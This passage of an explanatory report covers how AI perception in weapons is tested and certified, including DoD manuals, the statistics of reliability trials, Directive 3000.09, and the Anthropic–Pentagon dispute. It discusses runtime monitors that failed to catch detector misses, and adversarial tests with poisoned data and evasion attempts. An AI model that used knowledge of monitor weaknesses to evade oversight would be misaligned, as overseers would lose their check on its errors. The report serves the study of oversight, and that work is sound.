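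Empty surroundings can make perception much easier. A radar scanning an open stretch of sea has few objects to confuse with a missile, while a car in San Francisco has to track dozens of people and vehicles at once. Poor results on city streets therefore don't show that every weapon will perceive poorly. The advantage disappears once friendly or civilian traffic arrives, as the Patriot crews found in 2003.

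The consequences of errors also differ between cars and weapons. Car developers have good reason to set a low confidence threshold and accept many false detections, because a miss is usually worse than needless braking. So even if Cummings is right that cars have five crashes from false detections for each one from a miss, a weapon with the same network and a higher threshold could fail more often from misses than from false detections.

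### Generative AI

Cummings considers generative AI, which produces text or images, even less suitable for weapons than ordinary detectors. She argues that such models cannot reason reliably about physical space, do mathematics or check their own work. The military is nonetheless interested. A panel at the Air & Space Forces Association, a US group that supports those forces, described software agents that interpret a commander's intent and coordinate actions "at machine tempo" (AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*).

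Most of her evidence dates from 2020 to 2024 and concerns models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is out of date. She writes that GPT-4 achieves at best 53% on spatial reasoning, but the study she cites is about programs that generate pictures from text, and its first version appeared in February 2022, a year before GPT-4. Her claim about mathematics is also out of date, because AI systems proved major open theorems in 2026, some of them with computer-checked proofs. However, a weapon must give a correct answer every time from poor data, which is a different task from proving theorems.

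Jang recently tested that kind of reliability by having Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 language model, read operators' accounts of driverless-car crashes, then comparing its answers with separate data fields that the model never saw. The model was right 99.6% of the time about whether a crash had happened on a public road and 97.9% about injury severity, but only 74.4% about the type of crash. In 26 crashes, the point of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model recognised only 7 of them. Jang attributes this to the operators' wording, which influenced the model even though it was instructed to use only the point of contact. In another test, adding or removing irrelevant details changed the model's judgement of whether a crash was worth reporting to the police in about 18% of cases.

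Stronger models have appeared since, and reading reports differs from recognising tanks. But the error is relevant to targeting, where a model may read an old database entry that calls a school a naval building. A model that adopts the wording of its sources would repeat that mistake.

Cummings also objects that these models are non-deterministic, so the same question can get different answers. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If it gives "tank" 90% and "lorry" 10%, about one answer in ten will be "lorry". Engineers can make it always choose the most likely word, which makes the answers far more repeatable, but that word can still be wrong. An ordinary detector already gives practically the same answer whenever it receives the same image. It is still hard to predict because a weapon never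 receives exactly the same image twice, and a small change in the image can change the label. Tests therefore have to vary the scene rather than just repeat one trial many times.

### Test ranges instead of a ban

Cummings opposes a general ban on AI in weapons. She argues that the same AI runs household devices and plans routes for airliners, and that a ban would be impractical because important countries would not take part, as with the Ottawa Convention against anti-personnel mines. She instead proposes "meaningful human certification", in which people test a weapon beforehand and decide whether it is fit for use, since they may be unable to supervise a fast weapon in action. She wants NATO, the United Nations and interested countries to write specific test procedures and share physical ranges, with companies paying part of the cost.

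Cummings told Physics Today that her team drove cars towards an inflatable dummy at 40 mph a couple of hundred times and found that one driver-assistance system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. Physical tests on a weapons range, using tanks, buses and decoys in real fog, could reveal similar failures in weapons and would avoid the gap between simulated and real images.

The dual-use argument is weak, because a treaty can forbid a use without forbidding the technology. Countries ban chemical weapons and still make chlorine. Cummings accepts this in one case, since in 2025 she published a call to prohibit generative AI in any form of weapon control. The mine treaty is a mixed precedent, because about 160 countries joined it but the United States, Russia and China never did.

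Her account of the cars also raises a problem for test ranges. She says developers discovered the most troublesome failures only after the cars were on public roads, among people who did unexpected things. Staff at a range can stage only the situations they think of, and a crash like Cruise's in 2023 is far too rare to happen there by chance. Similar failures in a weapon might therefore appear only in war, where they could kill people. Ranges would still catch common failures, such as a detector that loses its targets in snow, and those probably cause most of the errors.

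Sharing results would be difficult too. Cummings complains that car companies don't share their lessons with one another, and armed forces have stronger reasons for secrecy, because an enemy who knew the conditions in which a weapon fails could use them to defeat it. Countries could share test methods and keep the scores secret, but outsiders would then have to trust each government's certificate. Governments would also have to renew these certificates after every software update and whenever the enemy changed its camouflage.

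A more basic disagreement is over what AI would replace. Belfer Center researchers think AI could plausibly reduce mistaken attacks, for instance by pausing an attack when it detects civilians or a humanitarian symbol. If so, a ban could lead to more deaths. Certification tests could show whether this is true if they also measured how often people make the same mistakes.

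## How the US military tests perception, and how many trials proof requires

Cummings proposes testing an AI weapon in advance and certifying it as fit for use. The US military's existing manual for such testing requires realistic data, tests against deception and retesting after software changes, but it sets no minimum reliability or number of trials. Showing with 95% confidence that a system works at least 99% of the time takes 299 trials without a failure. Doing this separately for 60 combinations of weather, target and terrain takes 17,940 trials. Recorded data, simulation and statistical models can greatly reduce the number of live trials, but they depend on assumptions that may not hold in bad weather or against an enemy.

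### What the manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing and live-fire testing, which examines how much damage a weapon does and how well it survives attack. The manual focuses on software trained on labelled examples, which includes most target-recognition networks. It excludes generative AI, including language models like the one in Maven.

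| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Realistic conditions | Test data that represent expected operations, including erroneous inputs and examples unlike the training data |
| Operating envelope | Evidence and a reasoned case for performance across all expected conditions, and a check on whether users can predict what the system does outside them |
| Adversaries | Live-fire tests that include poisoned data and attempts to evade the system or extract information from it |
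| Updates | A plan that states which changes to the system or its surroundings may require new tests |
| After fielding | Timely detection of changes in the incoming data, and support for returning to an earlier version |

Each weapons programme sets its own required performance, which is reasonable because a missile-defence battery and a reconnaissance drone need different error rates. But a recogniser that misses a fifth of its targets can satisfy the manual if its programme's requirement is no stricter than that.

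The manual was still in force in July 2026, when *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name), showed no changes to it. But its reach seems limited. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E, the independent test office, had only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes on its oversight list in February.

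Two non-binding guidebooks advise engineers on testing during development. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* still listed this guidebook in June 2026. Small changes in the input can change a network's output, and a vision network may have hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers with no obvious meaning. Testers therefore can't assume that a network that works in two similar scenes will also work in a scene between them. They also can't test every possible image, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10^24,082 possible versions.

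The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety to designers, developers and testers. Its recommended methods include adversarial testing, automated searches for the conditions at which performance breaks down, and continued testing after the military accepts a system. Nothing seems to have replaced it.

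### From stored pictures to the battlefield

Testers usually start with recorded pictures, which are cheap, and work towards live trials, which are expensive.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Misses and false detections in many recorded scenes | Failures in scenes nobody recorded |
| Altered images | The amount of added fog, glare or noise that causes failure | Whether real fog has the same effect |
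| Simulation | Behaviour during a whole attack, including dangerous situations | Effects the programmers left out |
| Hardware in the loop | Delays and faults in the real seeker and computer | Effects of real air and terrain |
| Live engineering trials | Performance of the whole weapon in real conditions | Most rare failures, because trials are few |
| Operational testing | Mistakes by typical users and problems with procedures | How a real enemy will adapt |
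| Monitoring after fielding | Changes in targets, surroundings and performance | Misses that nobody notices |

For tests on recorded data, the Department of Defense's manual distinguishes four data sets. Developers train the network on the first, tune it with the second, and share the third with the testers. The testers withhold the fourth, which must not contain any examples from the other three.

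Withholding data guards against the inflated scores that repeated comparisons produce. Suppose developers train 20 versions of a detector that each find 80% of targets, and test each version on 100 pictures. By luck alone, the best version will score about 87%. If the developers choose it, its score on new pictures will probably fall to about 80%. The withheld set also loses its value if developers keep adjusting the network to improve their score on it. According to the manual, testers should enlarge this set over time.

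A large collection of pictures may contain much less evidence than its size suggests, because successive video frames show nearly the same scene. If *N* pictures come from clips of *m* frames each, and *r* is the correlation between results within a clip,

equivalent number of independent pictures = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

If 10,000 pictures come from 100 clips of equal length, and pictures within a clip have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 198 independent pictures. Adding simulated fog to them helps find a detector's limits, as in the tests by Li and colleagues, but it doesn't add new streets or vehicles.

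In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the weapon's real seeker and computer to a simulator that supplies artificial scenes. Using the real computer matters for neural networks because developers often compress them to fit on it, for example by rounding their internal numbers. A compressed network may miss a faint target that the original barely detected. The manual tells testers to consider this effect, which they would overlook if they tested only the original network on a large computer.

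Operational testing also covers the people who use the weapon. StormBreaker's trials, for example, exposed wrong encryption keys and planning errors that no set of pictures could have revealed. Monitoring a weapon after it is fielded requires people to do it and data from the weapon, which is difficult to get from a drone that has no radio link. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, of ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, though some of the projects were still at an early stage.

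### When simulation can replace live trials

A simulated attack has to model the weapon's flight, the target's movement, the atmosphere and the sensor. Testers can run thousands of these attacks overnight, including ones with buses and friendly soldiers near the target, without putting anyone at risk. The Department of Defense's manual recommends simulation for rare and dangerous conditions and for exploring how a system fails.

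A companion manual, 5000.102, also still in force in July 2026, covers three checks on a simulation. Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended. Validation checks that its results match the real world closely enough for a given purpose, and accreditation is official approval for that purpose. The purpose matters because a simulator can predict a bomb's glide path to within a metre and still produce fog that affects a neural network quite differently from real fog.

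Comparing overall success rates is a weak way to validate a simulator. If the simulator predicts a 95% success rate and 19 of 20 live trials succeed, the weapon's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 99.9%. A better method is to recreate each live trial in the simulator and check whether the detector finds the same target, at a similar distance and with similar confidence.

A simulator that reproduces individual outcomes can save many live trials. If a weapon succeeds in 90% of attacks, measuring that rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 385 live trials. If a simulator gives the same outcome as the live trial in 96% of cases, testers can run it many thousands of times and correct the result using its average error in about 171 matched live trials. But if the simulator has the right success rate and its failures are unrelated to the live ones, the outcomes differ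 in 18% of cases. The same correction then takes about 769 live trials, twice as many as without a simulator.

Simulation is most likely to mislead outside the conditions in which testers have compared it with reality. A simulator that matches reality in thin fog may not match it in thick fog, where the sensor's noise matters more. Simulation can also overstate a detector's performance if developers and testers compute fog with the same equation. A detector trained on fog computed with the contrast law, which assumes that fog is evenly spread, may do well in a simulator that uses the same law but fail in a real valley, where fog drifts in banks.

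Some simulations leave out perception altogether. Volvo's simulation of the Uber crash assumed perfect sensors, so it could fairly test the braking system's decisions but not its ability to detect a pedestrian at night. In other cases, a simulated effect may not carry over to the real world. The small outdoor trial of Shrestha and colleagues' decals could not settle whether the effect they had in simulation did.

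### The arithmetic of zero failures

Suppose a weapon succeeds in each trial with probability *R*, its reliability, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is *R*ⁿ. To have confidence *C* that the reliability is at least *R*, testers need so many trials that a less reliable weapon would pass them all with a probability below 1 − *C*. Setting *R*ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives

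*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

rounded up to a whole number. The table shows the result for 95% confidence, along with the number of trials needed if one of them fails.

| Reliability to show | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Proving a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Even if all 54 of StormBreaker's valid releases had succeeded, they would have proved only that its reliability was at least 94.6%.

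Good weapons can also easily fail the zero-failure test. A weapon that is 99.5% reliable fails half as often as the requirement allows, yet has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to be about 99.965% reliable. Testers can plan to allow a few failures instead, but they have to choose the rule for passing beforehand. If they keep adding trials until the result looks good enough, the stated confidence is too high.

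The formula gives an average for the mixture of conditions in the trials. Passing 299 trials in clear weather doesn't show how a weapon performs in snow. Testing each of 60 combinations separately takes 60 × 299 = 17,940 trials, or more than 34 years at ten a week. That gives 95% confidence in each combination, but 95% confidence in all 60 at once would take 706 trials for each, or 42,360 in total.

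Proving that false detections are rare can take even more trials. In the Patriot example, the classifier had to mislabel no more than one friendly track in 400,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1.2 million independent friendly tracks without an error. No one could stage that many flights for a test, but recorded radar data from ordinary air traffic might supply them. The result would apply only to that kind of traffic, with working transponders and no jamming.

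### How designed experiments save trials

Testers rarely have to test every combination separately. The 60 combinations might come from five kinds of weather, four kinds of target and three kinds of terrain. In combinatorial testing, which the Department of Defense's manual lists among its methods, testers can choose trials so that every pair of conditions occurs at least once, which here takes 20 trials. These will expose a fault that always appears when, say, snow and forest occur together. But if the fault appears only one time in ten, a single trial in those conditions will miss it 90% of the time.

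To estimate success rates, testers can fit a statistical model to all the results. A common choice is logistic regression, in which *p* is the chance of success:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + weather effect + target effect + terrain effect

This model needs 10 numbers instead of 60 separate success rates: one for the baseline, four for the other kinds of weather, three for the other targets and two for the other terrains. Every trial in snow helps to estimate performance against all targets in snow. As a rough guide, the same average precision takes a sixth as many trials, or about 3,000 instead of 17,940. The estimate is less dependable near 99% reliability, because there are few failures to estimate the effects from.

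The saving depends on the effects combining in this simple way. Suppose a weapon succeeds 99% of the time on open ground in clear weather, and 97% of the time with either snow or forest alone. The model predicts 91% for a snowy forest. If snow on the branches hides vehicles completely, the true rate may be far lower. Li and colleagues found an effect of this kind in darkness and fog combined. Testers can add terms for such interactions, but each term requires more trials, and those trials have to include the combinations where testers expect trouble.

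Testers can need even fewer trials if they measure the margin by which a weapon succeeds. Suppose a seeker must detect a tank from at least 1,000 metres away, and its detection distance varies between trials with a standard deviation of 150 metres. If the distances follow a bell curve, 30 trials with an average of at least 1,460 metres show 99% reliability with 95% confidence. That is about a tenth of the 299 trials needed when testers record only success or failure. But 99% reliability depends on the worst one in a hundred attacks, and 30 trials can't show that the curve holds for those. For example, the seeker may not detect a tank under a net, which gives a detection distance of zero that doesn't fit the curve.

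To convert errors in single pictures into failed attacks or crashes, testers must also assume how strongly one miss predicts the next. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, considered a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. They put the detector's miss rate at about 23% of frames in the conditions they judged suitable. If the misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion. If the detector kept missing any vehicle it missed once, the probability would be 23%. Salvi and colleagues cautiously assumed that every miss leads to a crash. The true probability lies between these extremes, and testers can measure it only with video of whole approaches.

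### Edge cases and software updates

A rare situation can defeat a weapon every time yet barely affect its measured reliability. Suppose it occurs in one attack in 1,000. If testers choose conditions at random from expected operations, 299 trials have a 26% chance of including it. If they work from a list of planned conditions that omits it, they will never test it. The weapon's reliability can really be above 99% until an enemy discovers the situation and creates it in every attack.

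Software updates cause a different problem, because the trials tested the old version. Retraining a network can change its output even in scenes unrelated to the reason for the update. According to the Department of Defense's manual, training twice on the same data can produce different networks. An army that updates its software every three weeks to keep up with enemy camouflage can't repeat 299 live trials each time.

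Testers can transfer part of the old evidence by running both versions on the same recorded scenes. Suppose live trials showed with 95% confidence that the old version was at least 99% reliable, and that in 2,995 independent recorded scenes the new version never fails where the old one succeeded. Then, with 95% confidence, the update introduces errors in fewer than 0.1% of such scenes. The new version is therefore at least 98.9% reliable, with a combined confidence of at least 90%. This works only if the recordings represent the conditions of the live trials and the update changed only the software that processes them. The recordings also have to include situations that seem irrelevant to the update, as school buses did in Waymo's case.

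### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a perception system while it runs and raises an alarm when the system's output may be unreliable. Some monitors, like the novelty detector described in the section on Project Maven, look for unfamiliar images. Others check whether successive detections are physically possible, or look for unusual activity inside the neural network. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems includes runtime assurance, in which such an alarm can trigger a switch to a simpler, well-tested program that could, for instance, make a drone break off its attack.

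Salvi and colleagues measured how well five monitors predicted when a standard YOLO detector would miss objects in road pictures. The monitors received only information about the conditions, such as weather, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur. One monitor raised alarms at random. The new one, called fuzzy-based, grouped similar conditions and learned in which groups the detector was unreliable. The team trained the monitors on 6,127 pictures and tested them on about 2,300 others from conditions in which the team expected the detector to work well.

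| Monitor | Detector missed an object, alarm | Detector missed an object, no alarm | Detector was right, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Fuzzy-based | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

The percentages are shares of all test pictures. Naive Bayes and the decision tree, two standard methods, did about as well as chance. The fuzzy-based monitor rarely raised a false alarm, but it caught only about one in 24 of the pictures with a missed object. The first two columns add up to between 40% and 47%, depending on the row. They should add up to the same total in every row because the detector was the same, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

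Most of the missed objects were harmless, so the team separately counted the misses that could make the car hit a stopped vehicle ahead. The fuzzy-based monitor caught none of these roughly ten misses. The neural network caught about 85% but raised false alarms in 77% of all pictures. Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor improves safety without interrupting the car much, but the measurements support only the claim about interruptions. The team attributes the small gain to having already restricted the detector to suitable conditions. However, the detector still missed something in at least 40% of those pictures, so the monitor had many misses to catch.

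A monitor that receives the picture itself might do better than one that receives only a summary of the conditions. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the weapon. An attack drone can often hold fire with little harm when its monitor gives an uncertain result, but an air-defence battery can't, because the missile it is meant to stop is still approaching.

### Failures that testing cannot foresee

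*Known Unknowns*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), examines the limits of testing. A weapon can perform as its tests predict only if the data it collects in use are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data used in development (UNIDIR, 2021). Such data are hard to get in war. Holland Michel calls the resulting failures "known unknowns" because people can be sure that some will occur without knowing which.

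Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, list the most common data problems. Data may be incomplete, as when fog hides the bus beside a tank, or of low quality, as when a cheap camera blurs its image. They may also be false, as when they come from decoys or imitation satellite signals, or differ from the data used in development, as in the Air Force's overhead test. Testers can check for each problem separately, but on a real battlefield the problems may occur in combinations nobody has tested. In a swarm, one drone's error can also become another drone's input.

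Finding an error in testing is useful even if engineers can't correct it, because soldiers can then watch for it. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of radiators for people. If this never happened in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the detection. The article also describes a 2020 sales demonstration in which an algorithm that could supposedly tell military from civilian vehicles marked a walking person and a tree as identical targets. The error was visible in the company's own video, so it was foreseeable, but nobody had dealt with it.

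Holland Michel describes the failures of autonomous weapons as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", but "unforeseeable" is too strong for many of the cases that investigators have examined. Simple track tests could have exposed the faults in these cases, which include the Uber and Cruise crashes. But no list of such tests is ever complete, and safeguards don't always help. Spazian and colleagues warn that backup systems can make a weapon more complex or its operator less attentive. They consider autonomy feasible when it is limited to particular tasks under particular conditions. With such limits, a weapon encounters fewer untested situations and can do less harm in them.

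### The standard for road vehicles

Carmakers have an international standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, for hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in glare. Developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. Fog, for example, was a known hazard for Tesla's cameras, but Cruise apparently had not foreseen the hazard of a woman under its car. Developers reduce the risk from known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They also search for unknown hazards with simulations, track tests and road driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

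Like the Pentagon's manual, the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 doesn't set one reliability figure for every system. Developers have to choose a target, justify it and keep looking for new hazards after the car goes on sale. The standard emphasizes the search for unknown hazards more than the manual does. It leaves deliberate attacks to other standards, whereas the manual includes them in live-fire testing.

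Another civilian standard, ISO 34503, gives rules for describing an operating envelope. Salvi and colleagues followed it to describe their detector's envelope, which covers clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy weather but not rain or fog. The envelope also excludes city streets on clear nights at certain levels of brightness and contrast. Software can check such conditions during a drive. A similar description for a weapon could give the minimum visibility in metres, the permitted kinds of target and terrain, and the software version that passed the tests.

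## Rules on certification: the dispute over Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks

Test results protect people only if someone can refuse a weapon that performs badly. In the US, Directive 3000.09 gives a few senior officials that power, but only for some autonomous weapons, and it sets no maximum failure rate. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon does not seem to have made a new version public by early December. Congress, the AI company Anthropic and diplomats in Geneva have been arguing about how dependable a weapon must be before it may choose its own targets.

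### What the 2023 directive requires

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must undergo rigorous testing in realistic conditions, however the department buys it. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get an operator's input. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability of failures and the harm they do.

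The directive defines failure broadly to include the effects of jamming, false signals, decoys and unforeseen situations. A seeker that works as designed but attacks an inflatable tank has therefore failed. Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data, which matters if, for example, an enemy repaints its trucks.

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each attack. A commander who chooses the area, the hours and the kind of target, and then launches a weapon that searches by itself, may have exercised enough judgment. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe how US forces have worked so far, but the directive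 doesn't require it.

Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. The examples below show how the rules seem to apply.

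| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| StormBreaker, with a target the crew has chosen | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised air-defence battery firing automatically at missiles | No | Defends people against sudden attack |
| Drone that finds and jams enemy radars | No | Neither lethal nor physically destructive |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank | Yes | Autonomous and lethal |
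| Maven | Not covered | Not a weapon |

The exception for air defence exempts weapons only from the senior review, so they still have to pass the tests. It covers the kind of weapon that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The exception is reasonable because a crew under missile attack has no time to approve each shot. But it depends on a supervisor being able to step in, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute.

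The exception for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them. Tan points out that some weapons that can act autonomously enter service as semi-autonomous ones. Commanders need approval to use the autonomous mode, but a software setting may be all that separates the two modes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which could bring software like Maven under the directive.

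The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's section on testing.

### No figure for an acceptable failure rate

According to the directive's glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The directive doesn't specify those levels. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds of risk and reliability are set, and none seems to have been published. One reviewer could follow the directive and accept 29 trials without a failure, which show 90% reliability with 95% confidence, while another could follow it and require 299, which show 99% reliability with the same confidence.

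Different weapons need different performance standards, but Directive 3000.09 could require each programme to state its own in advance. For example, a programme might promise that when visibility is at least 500 metres, at most one attack in 100 will hit something other than the intended target. Officials would then know which trials to ask for and which results would count as failure.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of these weapons. Reliability figures would address only part of that criticism, because someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person will still object even if it makes few mistakes.

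### The order to update it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, required an update of Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and a review every year after that. It attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and orders the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it does not order weaker tests. The same policy section requires rigorous testing and evaluation, and the updated directive must be consistent with that whole section. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", a definition few of the detectors in the earlier sections would meet. It also calls for standard testing methods within 120 days and for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

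The Pentagon may have missed the September deadline, or it may have issued an update without publishing it. Until any update is public, outsiders cannot tell whether the testing requirements have changed.

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objecting to the pace. Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. That would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego's questions included how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon's autonomous-warfare group has staff who work on civilian harm. The senator asked for answers by 26 June, and told NOTUS the week after sending the letter that none had come.

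Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive as a Pentagon official, is less worried. He told NOTUS that the military will want weapons it can rely on, and that the existing text was written to adapt to new technology. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that hit the enemy and spare their own troops, but a weaker interest in sparing civilians, because a weapon can be useful to its owner and still endanger people near the target.

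Outsiders also can't tell whether the directive's review holds weapons back or is a formality. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the review to particular weapons. Outsiders would need to know how many weapons officials have approved or rejected, and how long those decisions took.

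### Fielding early or testing first

Soldiers can die while a useful weapon, such as an interceptor that protects a base from attack drones, waits for approval. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform the lengthy approvals for such interceptors. Hegseth has also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command because the purchasing system isn't keeping pace with the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The command is due to start operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

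Supporters of faster fielding can also argue that developers learn things from combat use that they cannot learn on a test range. At the front in Ukraine, weapons encountered shiny puddles and striped trucks without any tester having to think of them. Because the enemy keeps adapting, a two-year test may certify a weapon against camouflage that nobody uses any more.

Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, argues for caution from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. Ramos authorised fire, the platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos would welcome AI that warns of contradictions in such reports, but would not let it decide whether to fire in close ground combat, where a figure at a window may be hanging out laundry or aiming a rifle.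 Ramos accepts that autonomy may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, though the Patriot crews had trouble even there.

This story supports both sides, since a well-informed person made the mistake. A stronger argument for testing first is that a platoon leader's mistake affects one platoon, while a software fault affects every drone running that software.

Counting only lives, testing first is worth the delay if

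chance of a serious fault × chance that testing finds it × deaths the fault would cause > deaths caused by the delay

Suppose a six-month delay for testing leads to 12 deaths, the chance of a serious fault is 20%, and testing would find half of such faults. Testing then saves lives on average if the fault would kill more than 120 people before someone corrected it in service. For a one-month test that is equally likely to find the fault, but whose delay leads to only two deaths, the threshold is 20.

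The last number depends mostly on how quickly users would notice the fault. With a few supervised interceptors that send back recordings, the first accident would probably reveal it, so early fielding makes sense. With thousands of drones that search for targets without a radio link, the fault could kill many people before anyone recognised a pattern. Fielding a small number first and collecting their data would keep much of the benefit of early fielding at a lower risk.

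### Why a legal review needs test results

The law of war obliges attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires member states to examine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The US has not ratified the protocol, but its own Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary legal review before development and another before fielding.

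A lawyer can't answer the legal question without knowing how well the weapon perceives targets. For example, a hypothetical weapon might search an area containing 5 tanks and 50 civilian lorries and attack whatever it labels a tank.

| | Clear weather | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks recognised | 80% | 40% |
| Lorries labelled as tanks | 1% | 20% |
| Expected attacks on tanks | 4 | 2 |
| Expected attacks on lorries | 0.5 | 10 |
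| Share of attacks that hit lorries | 11% | 83% |

In snow, the weapon would attack five times as many lorries as tanks, and it would be hard to argue that it was being directed at a military target. A review based only on the clear-weather figures would miss this. The reviewer needs error rates for each condition in which the weapon may be used, or a restriction against using it in conditions for which there are no error rates. A commander needs the same figures to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

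Software updates complicate the legal review, because the law applies to how the weapon behaves now. If retraining raises the share of lorries it mislabels from 1% to 5%, it is in effect a different weapon from the one the lawyers approved. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of modified weapons, but it does not specify how large a change in error rates makes a new review necessary.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

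The same question was central to a contract dispute in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance within the US. It argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved. The Pentagon replied that it did not want AI weapons that operate without humans, but that it needed the models for all lawful purposes.

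On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that Hegseth quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted the "any lawful use" condition. The June memorandum ordered that no company be able to switch off or restrict an AI system that US forces depend on.

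The two sides were partly answering different questions, because Anthropic was arguing about whether the models are reliable and the Pentagon about who decides how to use them. An elected government has a good claim to decide which lawful weapons its forces use, and a supplier's veto in the middle of a war could get people killed. But the Pentagon's position is not evidence that the models are reliable enough. Whether a use is lawful depends partly on how often the weapon mistakes civilians for soldiers, so a promise of lawful use still has to be backed by test results.

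Neither side seems to have published any. Anthropic knows its own models well, but language models like Claude are not the networks that steer drones, so its warning applies more to software that picks targets from written reports. The Pentagon's testing manual for AI does not cover that software, because it excludes generative models.

Human Rights Watch also writes that a January 2026 Pentagon memo "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment. This is doubtful, because five months later Trump ordered an update of the directive that contains the requirement, and an official was still citing the directive in June. The memo more likely signalled that the Pentagon would reconsider its restrictions, as Liang (2026) suggests in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

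### Congress and the test office

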